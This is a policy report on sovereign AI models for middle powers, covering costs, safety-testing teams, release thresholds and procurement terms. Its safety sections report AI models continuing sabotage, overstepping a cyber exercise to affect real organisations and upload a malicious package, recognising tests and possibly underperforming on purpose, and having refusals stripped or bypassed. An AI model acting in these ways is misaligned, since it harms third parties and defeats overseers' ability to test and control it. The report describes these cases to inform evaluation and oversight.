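Trellis Data, an Australian company, has released Agentaus 1 for businesses and government. It has 220 billion parameters, about 50 per cent more than its predecessor, according to Telecompaper's *Trellis Data launches 220-billion-parameter sovereign AI model in Australia*. Trellis says the model ranks 43rd in the world but did not name the benchmark, so the ranking doesn't help a buyer. The parameter count is also a poor guide, since some models use only a small share of their parameters at a time.

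Agentaus 1 also uses part of a DeepSeek model. Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026) says this raises "national security questions". An Australian agency could still run Agentaus 1 without asking anyone's permission. But officials who won't give sensitive work to a Chinese open-weight model have the same reason not to give it to Agentaus 1, which offers little more for that work than a free download of DeepSeek.

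The start-up Sovereign Australia AI said in 2025 that it had ordered 256 Nvidia B200 chips to train its own models and would set aside A$10 million to pay copyright holders. In a year those chips would supply about 2.2 million chip-hours, half the number in the R1 example. Each chip is considerably faster, though, so the company could attempt one modest run a year, with little left for experiments.

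Meanwhile the Australian government is widening its choice of suppliers. iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reports that GovAI, the government's AI platform for public servants, now offers models from Google, Nvidia and others. Using several American suppliers would still give little protection against an order covering all of them.

### What would change the two governments' positions

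Chatham House considers fully home-grown AI "not realistic in economic or practical terms" for Britain. That is true of the whole chain from chips to frontier models, but a fallback is much cheaper. The table below applies the earlier worked example, with the same starting assumptions, to Britain (annual economic output of about $4 trillion) and Australia (about $1.8 trillion).

| Assumption changed | Yearly benefit to Britain | Yearly benefit to Australia |
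|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | $180 million |
| Yearly chance of a cut-off is 1% | $80 million | $36 million |
| Government trusts open weights with 90% of the work | $100 million | $45 million |

A project built around a $10 million run would cost roughly $60–115 million with staff, and one on Z.ai's scale about $360 million a year. A model costs the same to develop whatever the size of the country, so the case is more than twice as strong for Britain as for Australia. On the central assumptions, Britain could narrowly justify the larger project, while Australia could justify only the smaller one. The Productivity Commission's figure of A$116 billion, spread evenly over ten years, implies a loss of about 0.4 per cent of output instead of 1 per cent. That would cut the Australian benefit to about US$75 million and bring the smaller project close to break-even.

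Cost alone is therefore no longer reason enough for Britain to refuse to build a model, though it arguably was in 2023. A small project would fit within the Sovereign AI Fund's budget. A further fall in training costs would have little effect on the case for building, because free models would improve as well. A lasting American restriction on several companies at once, or an end to new open-weight releases, would affect it much more. The best evidence would come from the trials the Council for Science and Technology wants, if they compared British models with free ones on health and security work. A clear British lead would justify building, while a tie would favour running the free models.

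The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposes preparing for the second outcome with a national open-source lab. The lab would fine-tune and distil existing models for fields such as health, and build tools and safety checks that departments could share.

Australia's position depends more on what Anthropic and OpenAI decide. If they decline to train there, or come without promising equal access to their models, hosting would give the government no more security than buying does. The government's cheapest remedy would be to adapt Apertus or K2-Horizon, whose developers published the training data as well as the weights. At Singapore's rate, the computing would cost about $150,000, and the adapted model would avoid the main objection to Agentaus 1.

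## The testing and safety capacity a model builder needs

A government that trains its own model, or adapts K2-Horizon or Apertus, has to do its own safety testing. Plans for national models rarely include a team to do it.

Staying behind the frontier only delays the arrival of dangerous abilities. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level hacking tasks set by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. In November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its top rating for cyber risk, "Critical". If the best open-weight models stay six to eight months behind on demanding work, they will match GPT-6.2 Astra between May and July 2027. A national project trailing by 16 to 20 months would match it between March and July 2028. Its testers would know what to look for, because the leading companies would have met the same problems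 first.

Publishing the weights makes any mistake permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. AISI adds that people who have the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The abilities of the largest models also soon reach models that people can run at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

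Publishing a national model adds little danger if a stronger model is already free to download, because a criminal will use the stronger one. The argument about permanence therefore applies mainly to the lab proposed in *Against Comparative Advantage*, which would try to beat the best open-weight models. A modest fallback model poses a different risk. The government would connect it to tax records, hospital systems and power companies, so its failures would do the most harm at home.

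### Tests while the model is still training

Developers used to do most of their safety testing shortly before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while developers are still building the model. During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use software tools many thousands of times, so it can pick up an unsafe habit or access a computer it shouldn't before anyone has decided to release it. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing this kind of training to improve safety after a run of incidents in 2026.

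A national team can do a cheap version of this by running a short set of hacking and obedience tests on some of the copies that engineers save during training, and stopping to investigate if a score jumps. The training machines should also have no open route to the internet.

### Hacking and biology

According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 risk report covers three dangers: a model acting against its developer's intentions in high-stakes work, AI speeding up AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. A middle power can't skip weapons or hacking, but it can mostly skip the second danger, since a model behind the frontier won't speed up research more than the models researchers can already buy.

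In biology tests, a model usually has to plan laboratory work or find the mistake in a failed experiment, and testers compare its answers with those of trained scientists. In a more convincing design, testers give some novices the model and others only the internet, then measure how much better the first group does. Such trials are slow and need specialists, whom a state is most likely to find in its defence and public health laboratories. The questions also have to stay secret, because a good set would help a weapon maker.

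Hacking is easier to test, since a model either breaks into a system or doesn't. AISI's July 2026 study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro is a useful example for a national team because it tested followers. AISI used 70 short tasks, chosen from a set of 96 so that it could compare the results with those of older models:

| Difficulty | Human experience a task typically requires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
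| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The tasks cover finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites and breaking codes. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5. AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, and each model matched the same counterparts as before.

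AISI then gave each model ten runs, of up to 100 million tokens each, at "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model for hacking even at its release.

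The study has several weaknesses. The network had no defenders watching for intruders. AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost its way in a long task. The expert score is based on 40 attempts, five at each of eight tasks, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily be chance. Still, the results are good enough to place a model within a few months of a known one, which is most of what a national team needs.

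The tests cost little to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 for GLM-5.2, $85 for the two Claude Opus models and $1.19 for V4-Pro. At GLM-5.2's price, all 350 attempts at the short tasks and all ten runs on the network would cost less than $900.

Building the tests is the expensive part. AISI spent five months on its hardest network, Zero Energy, working with the security firm SpecterOps, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted way in. OpenAI's models solved it on first use, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported:

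| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test conditions helped the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off. The network also had no active defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer.

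Model builders behind the frontier can use tests that the leading models have outgrown. AISI no longer learns much about the strongest models from The Last Ones, but the test still distinguished GLM-5.2 from Opus 4.6. A national institute could borrow it and save months of work.

### Honesty and obedience

A capable model may also mislead its users or ignore limits on its actions. AISI tested this by giving Claude models safety research to do and watching for sabotage, and none of them started any. In a harder version, testers placed each model in the middle of a job in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none.

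A low failure rate matters more in a system that handles thousands of requests. At 3 per cent, a hospital network running 10,000 such jobs a year would have 300 failures. Real jobs seldom begin with sabotage already in progress, so the actual number would be far lower, but nobody knows by how much.

The clearest evidence of disobedience came by accident, in a hacking exercise described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left internet access on because a real attacker would have it. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

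Anthropic had found similar behaviour in exercises that an outside partner ran for it. Its staff told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judges that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

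A national team that copied AISI's old method would have run the same risk. AISI paused its most dangerous tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most testing about two months after publishing its report on the incident.

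### Safeguards and stolen weights

Testers check a model's safeguards by trying to defeat them. If the model runs on government servers, they should attack the whole system, including the filters on requests and answers and any second model that monitors the first. If the model's weights will be public, they should assume that users will remove its refusals, and measure what it can do without them. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by simply asking again. Adapting a model can also weaken its safeguards, so a team that adds Tamil or Welsh should repeat these attacks in that language.

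The monitor that watches an AI model at work is often another AI model, which reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening.

If the government keeps the weights private, it has to protect them from theft. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek V3 is a file of about 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The government can limit how fast data leaves the building. At 10 megabits a second, copying that file out would take about six days, long enough for someone to notice. It can also restrict who can copy the weights and keep them on machines with few outside connections.

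In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a five-level scale for the security of model weights, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. Reaching the top level is a large undertaking, and a fallback model no better than free ones doesn't need it, since a foreign intelligence service would gain nothing by stealing the weights. A model trained on military or intelligence data needs strong protection. So would Cohere's next models if the company trains them in HUMAIN's Saudi data centres, which Canadian officials could not inspect without permission.

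Publishing the weights ends the worry about theft, but an intruder could still tamper with the training data or the weights before release.

### Deciding whether to release

A release threshold is a test result, chosen in advance, that would stop a release or require more protection. Without one, a team that has spent two years and $100 million on a model will find reasons to release it.

Leading companies publish thresholds but also revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its "Critical"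 rating. A company can respond to a high rating by strengthening safeguards instead of withholding the model, but those safeguards don't carry over to published weights.

A national developer therefore needs separate rules for using a model and for publishing it. They might look like this:

| Test result, with refusals removed | Use on government computers | Publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No better at hacking or biology than free models | Yes | Yes |
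| Clearly better than free models at either | Yes, with filters and monitoring | Not yet |
| Breaks the limits testers set | Only if a person approves each action | Not until the developer has fixed it |

Under the top row, free models can keep getting more dangerous without any developer exceeding its own limit, if each one justifies its releases by what others have already published. A government could add a fixed limit, such as refusing to publish any model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon, whatever else is available.

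### Finding and reporting incidents

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how much work it takes to learn what a model has done. Its first scan covered about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. The scan missed a fourth, from January 2026, and Anthropic came across the missing records only in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million records that contained signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

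Anthropic told everyone affected. A state developer needs a rule requiring it to do the same, with a deadline and a named recipient outside the ministry, because the officials who learn of an incident first will often be the ones it embarrasses. The developer also needs to keep complete records from the first training run so that it can search them later.

### What the leading developers can't show

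Few companies have spent more on safety testing than Anthropic, and outside reviewers still found its evidence insufficient. The company's case on misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, is that its models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, that the expected harm from known faults is low, that severe hidden faults are very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the damage if the company were wrong.

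In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

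Cotra thinks the problem extends beyond one company because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. She adds that a good score may only mean the developer trained the model to do well on that test. Auditors can't verify a developer's claims about this risk until those claims are stated precisely.

Models have also become better at telling when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This can spoil the result, according to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, because a model may hide abilities by doing badly on purpose or behave better than it would in ordinary use. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, so good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence that a model would behave well in a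 tax office.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings to check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. They can then look for internal activity associated with being tested, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. A government that pays to use a foreign model will seldom get this access from the supplier, but one that has the weights can give its testers full access. This is an advantage of building or adapting a model over buying.

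A follower also benefits from the argument that METR found most persuasive, which is that a model well behind the frontier is probably too weak to deceive its developers on a large scale. A national team should therefore put capability tests first, and check for deliberate underperformance by briefly training a copy of the model on the tasks and seeing whether its scores rise sharply.

### The public bodies that could do the work

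Countries that might build a national model have very different testing bodies. Most of the figures below date from their launches:

| Body | Mandate | Money | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models and advises ministers | About £66 million a year in 2025, with more than 100 technical staff | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Funds and carries out research on AI risks | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | None |
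| Australian AI Safety Institute | Tests models and advises existing regulators | A$29.9 million | None of its own |
| INESIA (France) | Coordinates four existing public bodies | No large separate budget | None of its own |
| Gulf states | Split among data authorities, security agencies and developers | Not separate from other AI spending | Varies |

AISI has by far the longest record of published tests. It has tested more than 30 systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has published results on hacking, sabotage and monitoring. The Canadian, Australian and French bodies have done their best-known testing in joint exercises with other institutes. AISI relies on developers' cooperation and says it isn't trying to impose requirements on them, so the White House could interrupt its access in September 2026 by asking American companies to stop providing it.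 An institute testing its own government's model would not have that problem.

Canada's institute may soon have more to do. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the June strategy pledged C$50 million for the institute and C$130 million to turn AI research into products. The government has committed up to 32 times as much to Cohere as to the institute.

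France set up INESIA in January 2025 without creating a new agency. It brings together the national cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a group of government data specialists. The legal powers belong to the European Commission, which can demand access to general-purpose models and fine their developers under the EU's AI Act. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The $10 million run in the earlier example took 4 × 10²⁴. As training gets cheaper, more capable models will fall below that threshold every year, and the strictest duties won't apply to them unless the Commission designates them individually.

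In the Gulf, model builders and overseers overlap. Saudi Arabia's data authority, SDAIA, developed ALLaM and also enforces the kingdom's data protection law. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, and the adviser's office would have an obvious interest in testing foreign and domestic models. No Gulf state was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes.

### A minimum team and its cost

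A country with no testing body could manage with about 45 people for a model behind the frontier. The numbers are a rough estimate and assume that the country borrows or buys most of its tests:

| Work | Staff | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | 8 | Tester |
| Biology and chemistry tests | 5 | Tester |
| Honesty, obedience and the model's internal workings | 8 | Tester |
| Attacks on safeguards | 5 | Tester |
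| Software and isolated test machines | 7 | Tester |
| Management, law and publication | 4 | Tester |
| Weight security, monitoring and incident records | 8 | Developer |

Salaries would come to about $11 million a year at $250,000 a person including overheads, which is less than a junior researcher earns at OpenAI or Anthropic. Renting 100 H100 chips around the clock would add $2.6 million at late-November prices. Another $7 million for test networks, specialist contracts, secure rooms and an outside review would bring the total to about $21 million, roughly a quarter of AISI's budget.

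Some of the equipment is already for sale. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made simulated networks that the company will host and run for a customer. A small institute could start with these. It could commission its own later, because a developer could buy the ready-made networks too and train its model on them.

The team would add 18 to 35 per cent to the $60–115 million cost of a project built around a $10 million run, and about 6 per cent to the cost of one on Z.ai's scale. For Australia, the lower estimate of the loss from a cut-off gave a yearly benefit of about $75 million. That was close to break-even for the smaller project before testing, but with the team included, the cheapest version costs $81 million.

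Testing costs also won't fall with the price of training. If the cost of a given run falls by a factor of 4.47 a year, the $10 million run will cost about $500,000 in two years, while the testing team will still cost $21 million and may need harder tests. A state that adapts a model that AISI or its American counterpart has already tested could focus its testing on what its own training changed, perhaps with half the staff.

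### What countries can share

In November 2024, ten members, including Britain, Canada, Australia, France and the EU, founded a network of AI safety institutes that is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025 Singapore led an exercise in which members tested the same models in ten languages, including French and Telugu. This work is well suited to sharing because no institute has native speakers of every language, and a test written for Malay is useful to anyone whose model will serve Malay speakers.

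Members can also share the software that runs the tests, results for open-weight models, and simulated networks like The Last Ones. If every institute tested GLM-5.2's successor separately, they would mostly repeat each other's work. Instead, one could run the hacking tests and another the biology tests. They would need to agree on test settings such as the number of attempts and the token limit, because changing either can alter a model's score.

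Other things are harder to share. Biology test questions are sensitive, and a list of ways past the safeguards on a French government model would be valuable to France's enemies. Tests also become less useful if too many people see them, so each country should keep a small private set to check the shared results against. And a country can't borrow another's engineers in an emergency, because their own government will want them.

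### Keeping the tester independent

Canada's government will soon own part of Cohere, and it also funds the institute best placed to test Cohere's models. Cohere has promised to keep working with that institute, but the wording published by the Prime Minister of Canada doesn't require the company to submit a model for testing before release. A bad result would reduce the value of the government's shares and embarrass the ministers who bought them, so the institute's staff could feel pressure to be lenient even if nobody orders them to be.

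Private testers face a similar difficulty. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or remove any part of it, but did neither. It gave METR much more access for the November assessment, but because of its redactions, readers have to take METR's main conclusions largely on trust.

A state can set better terms because it writes the rules. The institute should answer to a different minister from the one who funds the model. Its budget should be fixed for several years so that a minister can't cut it after an unwelcome result. It should have a right to the model's weights and training records, and decide what to publish, except for details that would help an attacker. Ministers could still overrule its advice against a release, but they would have to do so publicly.

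Independent testers are harder to find in a small country, where the people able to test a model are often the people who built it or hope to work for its developer. Britain hasn't fully separated testing from advising either. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* names Jade Leung as both the Prime Minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer. Her dual role does little harm while the government has no model to promote, but it would be awkward if ministers backed a British one.

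Exchanging testers would help. Canada's institute could test a French government model while INESIA tested Cohere's, with each side free to publish. Neither would have a financial stake in the model it tested, although allies may be reluctant to criticise each other's projects. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha would rule out Germany as a neutral tester, because Berlin will also want the company to succeed.

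## Procurement: what a government must be able to specify, check and leave

An institute can test a state lab's model because ministers can order the lab to open its records. If a private company builds the model, the government needs a contract that gives its testers the same access. The contract also settles whether the government can change the model, move it to other computers and keep using it if the company is sold or goes bankrupt.

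### Ways to pay for a model

| Form | What the state gets | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A developer with more money for chips or research | The developer usually owns the result |
| Equity stake | A share of the company's value, and sometimes votes | Owning shares gives no right to use the product |
| Advance purchase | A model that meets a standard agreed before anyone builds it | The standard may be out of date on delivery |
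| Framework contract | Agreed prices and terms on which agencies can order | The supplier has no guaranteed sales to borrow against |
| In-house lab | The model, its training data and an experienced team | Civil service pay makes hiring hard, and ministers may keep a weak lab open |

Canada has used the first two with Cohere, and France's armed forces have a framework agreement with Mistral. Neither country has published a promise to buy a particular model once it exists. Many governments bought Covid-19 vaccines through promises of this kind.

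An advance purchase moves the risk of failure to the developer, which will charge for it. Suppose a model would cost $60–115 million to develop and the developer thinks it has an even chance of meeting the standard. It will want at least $120–230 million if it succeeds, so the state pays about as much on average as it would with a grant. The advantage is that a developer that doubts its own model will not sign. However, a young company may be unable to borrow the money for development, so the state may have to pay part of the price at agreed stages.

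Setting the performance standard is the hard part. A government that asked in January 2025 for a model as good as DeepSeek R1 might have received one in mid-2026 that was worse than several it could download for free. It would do better to require the model to beat the best open-weight model available on the delivery date, on tests that the bidders have not seen. This makes the contract riskier for the developer, but it keeps the state from paying for a model no better than a free one.

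### Terms that make a model sovereign

A contract can call a model sovereign without giving the government any of the practical abilities the word implies. Officials can check each of these abilities before making the final payment or during the first year:

| Term | What to specify | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A current copy, with the right to run and modify it after the contract ends | Government engineers load and fine-tune it without the supplier's help |
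| Hosting | Machines that the government controls | Disconnect them from the internet for a week |
| Data | Ownership of the government's records, prompts and any weights trained on them | Ask the supplier to return all of it in a usable format |
| Acceptance | Minimum scores on the buyer's own secret tests | Run the tests before the final payment |
| Audit | Access to weights, training records and incident reports | Carry out an audit in the first year |
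| Price | The cost of running the model for as long as the government needs it | Measure the chips it uses on a sample of real work |
| Exit | A named replacement | Move a live service to the replacement and back |

The copy of the weights has to be in the country from the start. Some software contracts use escrow, in which a third party holds a copy and releases it if the supplier fails. If that third party is in the United States, releasing the weights to a foreign government would be an export, and an order like the one in June 2026 could block it. The disconnection test matters because some commercial software stops working when it can't contact its maker to confirm the licence.

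Mondaq's *Procuring trust*, a legal briefing on British public contracts, points out that ownership questions arise over fine-tuning, outputs and training data, as well as the records a government puts in. A supplier that owns the fine-tuned weights owns the improvements made with the government's records. The government should also ask for the right to train other models on the outputs, because without it, distilling the old model into a replacement could breach the contract.

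Acceptance tests need enough questions to distinguish models that meet the contract's standard from those that fall short. If a contract requires 90 per cent accuracy, a model that is right 85 per cent of the time has about a one in ten chance of passing a 100-question test, while a model that is right exactly 90 per cent of the time would fail almost half the time. With 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 88 per cent, the 90 per cent model passes about 98 times in 100 and the 85 per cent model less than once in 100. Officials who know the work have to write those 1,000 realistic questions about tax or hospital records, and replace them when they leak.

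Comparing bids on purchase price alone can lead a government to choose the model that costs more overall. Suppose one bidder charges $10 million for a model that needs 1,000 H100 chips to serve the government's staff, and another charges $30 million for one that needs 600. At the late-November rent of $2.95 per chip per hour, the chips cost about $26 million a year for the first model and $15.5 million for the second. Over five years, the purchase price and chip rental total $139 million for the first and $108 million for the second.

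Switching models takes longer than most contracts assume. If a government has 200 applications built on one model, and an engineer needs two weeks to move and retest each, the switch takes 400 engineer-weeks. Finishing within the 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable would take more than 150 engineers. The government can shorten the switch by keeping its prompts and tests in a form that works with any model, and by rehearsing it each year on its most important services. Britain's small contract with Arondite pays for part of this preparation in the armed forces.

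### What public rules require

Canada has unusually specific binding rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when federal departments use software to make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing benefit applications and deciding who may enter the country.

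Before using such a system, a department must publish an assessment that rates the system's impact from level I (little or none) to level IV (very high and often irreversible). At level IV, the department must consult at least two qualified experts, publish their findings and get approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees spending. A person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

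For proprietary software, the directive requires departments to receive and safeguard every released version of the components they use. The government must also keep the right to test those components, and to bring in outside auditors, when an investigation or court case requires it. Taken literally, the requirement to receive every version would stop a department from using Claude or ChatGPT over the internet to help decide benefit claims, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't hand over their models. Departments may read "software components" more narrowly, since the directive never mentions weights. The directive gives departments no right to modify a model or to keep using it after a contract ends. It also doesn't cover translation, cyber defence or any other work that involves no decision about a person.

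Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers government agencies an *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* with clauses on audits, incident reports, the product's underlying model, the return of data and a "circuit breaker" for disengaging the system. Under the template, a cloud subscription can't renew automatically, and the buyer can extend it on the same terms, which protects an agency from a sudden price rise. Terms that a supplier asks staff to accept by clicking "I agree" have no force.

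The template covers only AI that runs on the seller's cloud or a third party's. The agency plans to add terms for AI that runs on the buyer's own machines, as a sovereign model needs to. The clauses on acceptance testing and source code are optional, and no clause heading mentions model weights. *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance* (Pollock, 2026) reports that buyers and sellers using one of the government's main technology purchasing panels had asked for clearer guidance on AI provisions and pricing.

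The template also forbids sellers from using AI systems that the government has banned. In February 2025, a government security direction banned DeepSeek's products from federal agencies' computers. An agency considering Agentaus 1, the Australian model that uses part of a DeepSeek model, would have to find out whether that ban covers the model.

The British government relies mostly on advice. Its 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement* tell buyers to count whole-life costs, keep testing after launch, plan for the end of the contract and reduce dependence on one supplier through open standards and royalty-free licences. They also advise against "black-box" algorithms, which is hard to follow with language models because nobody can fully explain how one reaches an answer. The Crown Commercial Service's *Buyer’s Guidance* adds switching costs and hidden costs to the list. It says central departments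 must follow the government's wider technology playbook or explain why they haven't.

Departments can do more than the guidance calls for. In 2025 two British ministries tendered for an AI tool meant to cut the time for planning decisions from more than eight weeks to four, and gave shortlisted bidders two weeks to build working prototypes. Prototypes show officials what a product can do, which a written bid can't, but they reveal little about its price or reliability two years later.

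A Canadian defence contract shows how costs can grow after signing. According to *Canada's AI strategy shouldn't include secret Palantir bills* (Vigier, 2026), the Department of National Defence signed a C$14.4 million contract in 2020 with the Canadian arm of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, without disclosing it. More than a dozen amendments raised the contract's value to about C$44.4 million by October 2025, and the department had by then spent slightly more than that.

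Vigier wants the government to buy Canadian products, and some of the increase may have paid for extra work. But a department that triples a contract through amendments never finds out what a competitor would have charged for the larger job. As a safeguard, the government could publish every amendment and hold a new competition once a contract's value has risen by, say, half.

### Government as the first big customer

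Anchor purchasing means promising a young supplier enough business to let it grow. Canada's AI strategy describes the government as a "strategic anchor customer" for domestic AI companies. *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) announces the new agency responsible for organising this, which combines the federal government's main technology services.

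Brookings compares two European projects, Airbus and Gaia-X. Airbus had one company responsible for delivery and airlines that placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a cloud project, had a standards association, little capital and no product that anyone had to deliver, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. Brookings thinks the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would add criteria other than price to public purchasing, is a small step that may not change what officials buy.

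Government orders alone would probably not cover the cost of a large model. If a developer keeps 30 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for inference and its other costs, it would need $1.2 billion in yearly sales to fund a programme on Z.ai's scale, which costs about $360 million a year including staff. A project built around a $10 million training run would need $200–380 million in sales to recover its costs within a year. Few middle-power governments buy that much AI from one company, so the developer also has to win private and foreign customers. That will be easier if government departments have chosen its product freely.

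Officials can face pressure to buy domestic products without a formal order. *Support for Canadian AI is already part of public-sector policies* (Kervin, 2026) reports a KPMG survey in which 76 per cent of Canadian public servants said their organisation's policy favoured Canadian AI firms whenever possible. "Whenever possible" leaves room for judgement, and the Palantir contract shows that departments still buy American products. But officials working under such a policy may be reluctant to justify rejecting a domestic model.

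Buying a weaker domestic model can cost a government more than the subsidy the purchase replaces. If 100,000 civil servants each save half an hour less a week with the domestic model than with the best alternative, then at $50 an hour and 46 working weeks the government loses $115 million of staff time a year. That is more than twice the value of a $50 million contract, and it appears in no budget. The government would do better to pay the developer directly and let staff use the stronger model.

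As a compromise, a government could promise the domestic developer a minimum amount of business instead of exclusive use, and place that business where control matters most. A defence ministry could commit to the domestic model for secret files, while a transport ministry chose freely. Departments could also have a right to leave if the domestic model fell behind a free one on their own tests.

The preference also requires a definition of "domestic". *Disguise Canadian?* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Canadian government described three companies working on a procurement chatbot as based in Ottawa, although all three have their headquarters abroad. *Who gets to count as ‘Canadian’ in tech procurement?* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the Canadian Shield Institute wants tighter rules on which companies qualify. Headquarters would be a poor test of sovereignty, because Cohere would pass even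 if it trained its models in Saudi Arabia, and an American open-weight model on a server in Ottawa would fail.

### Shareholder, customer and regulator

When a government owns part of a developer, its purchases from that developer affect the value of its own shares. Investors value Cohere at more than 60 times its yearly revenue. If they applied the same multiple to a new C$10 million government contract, Cohere's value would rise by C$600 million and the government's stake of about 4 per cent would rise by about C$24 million. On paper, the government would gain more than it spent, even if nobody used the software. Investors would probably discount sales to a shareholder, but ministers who have promised voters a good return would still be reluctant to cancel the contract.

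When a government owns an AI company, its ministers also decide the privacy, copyright and safety rules that affect the company's costs. They may be lenient with it, or a competitor may suspect them of doing so and stop bidding. Fewer bidders would leave the government more dependent on the company it owns.

Canada has already faced a personal version of this conflict. *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026) describes a parliamentary hearing in November with Pichette, the head of Digital Transformation Canada. Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, had sat on Cohere's board and worked at Inovia Capital, a Cohere investor. In November 2025 he had urged the government to back Cohere as a national champion, and he knew about the talks on a federal investment before he took the job.

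Pichette told MPs that he had left the board and had had no contact with Cohere since. His Inovia investments would go "in the coming weeks" into a blind trust, which keeps an owner from knowing or directing what he holds. The agency's chief operating officer would make decisions about Cohere. These usual remedies deal with Pichette's own money but do less about his influence, since the chief operating officer is his subordinate. They also don't address the government's own interest, which doesn't depend on his ties to Cohere.

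Separating the roles would help more. The state company that negotiated the purchase could hold the shares but have no say in contracts. The purchasing agency could publish its test results whenever Cohere won, and an official outside the agency could hear complaints from losing bidders. The safety institute would report to a third minister. France could use a similar arrangement for Mistral, since its public investment bank owns shares in the company and its ministries buy the models.

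### The skills a buying team needs

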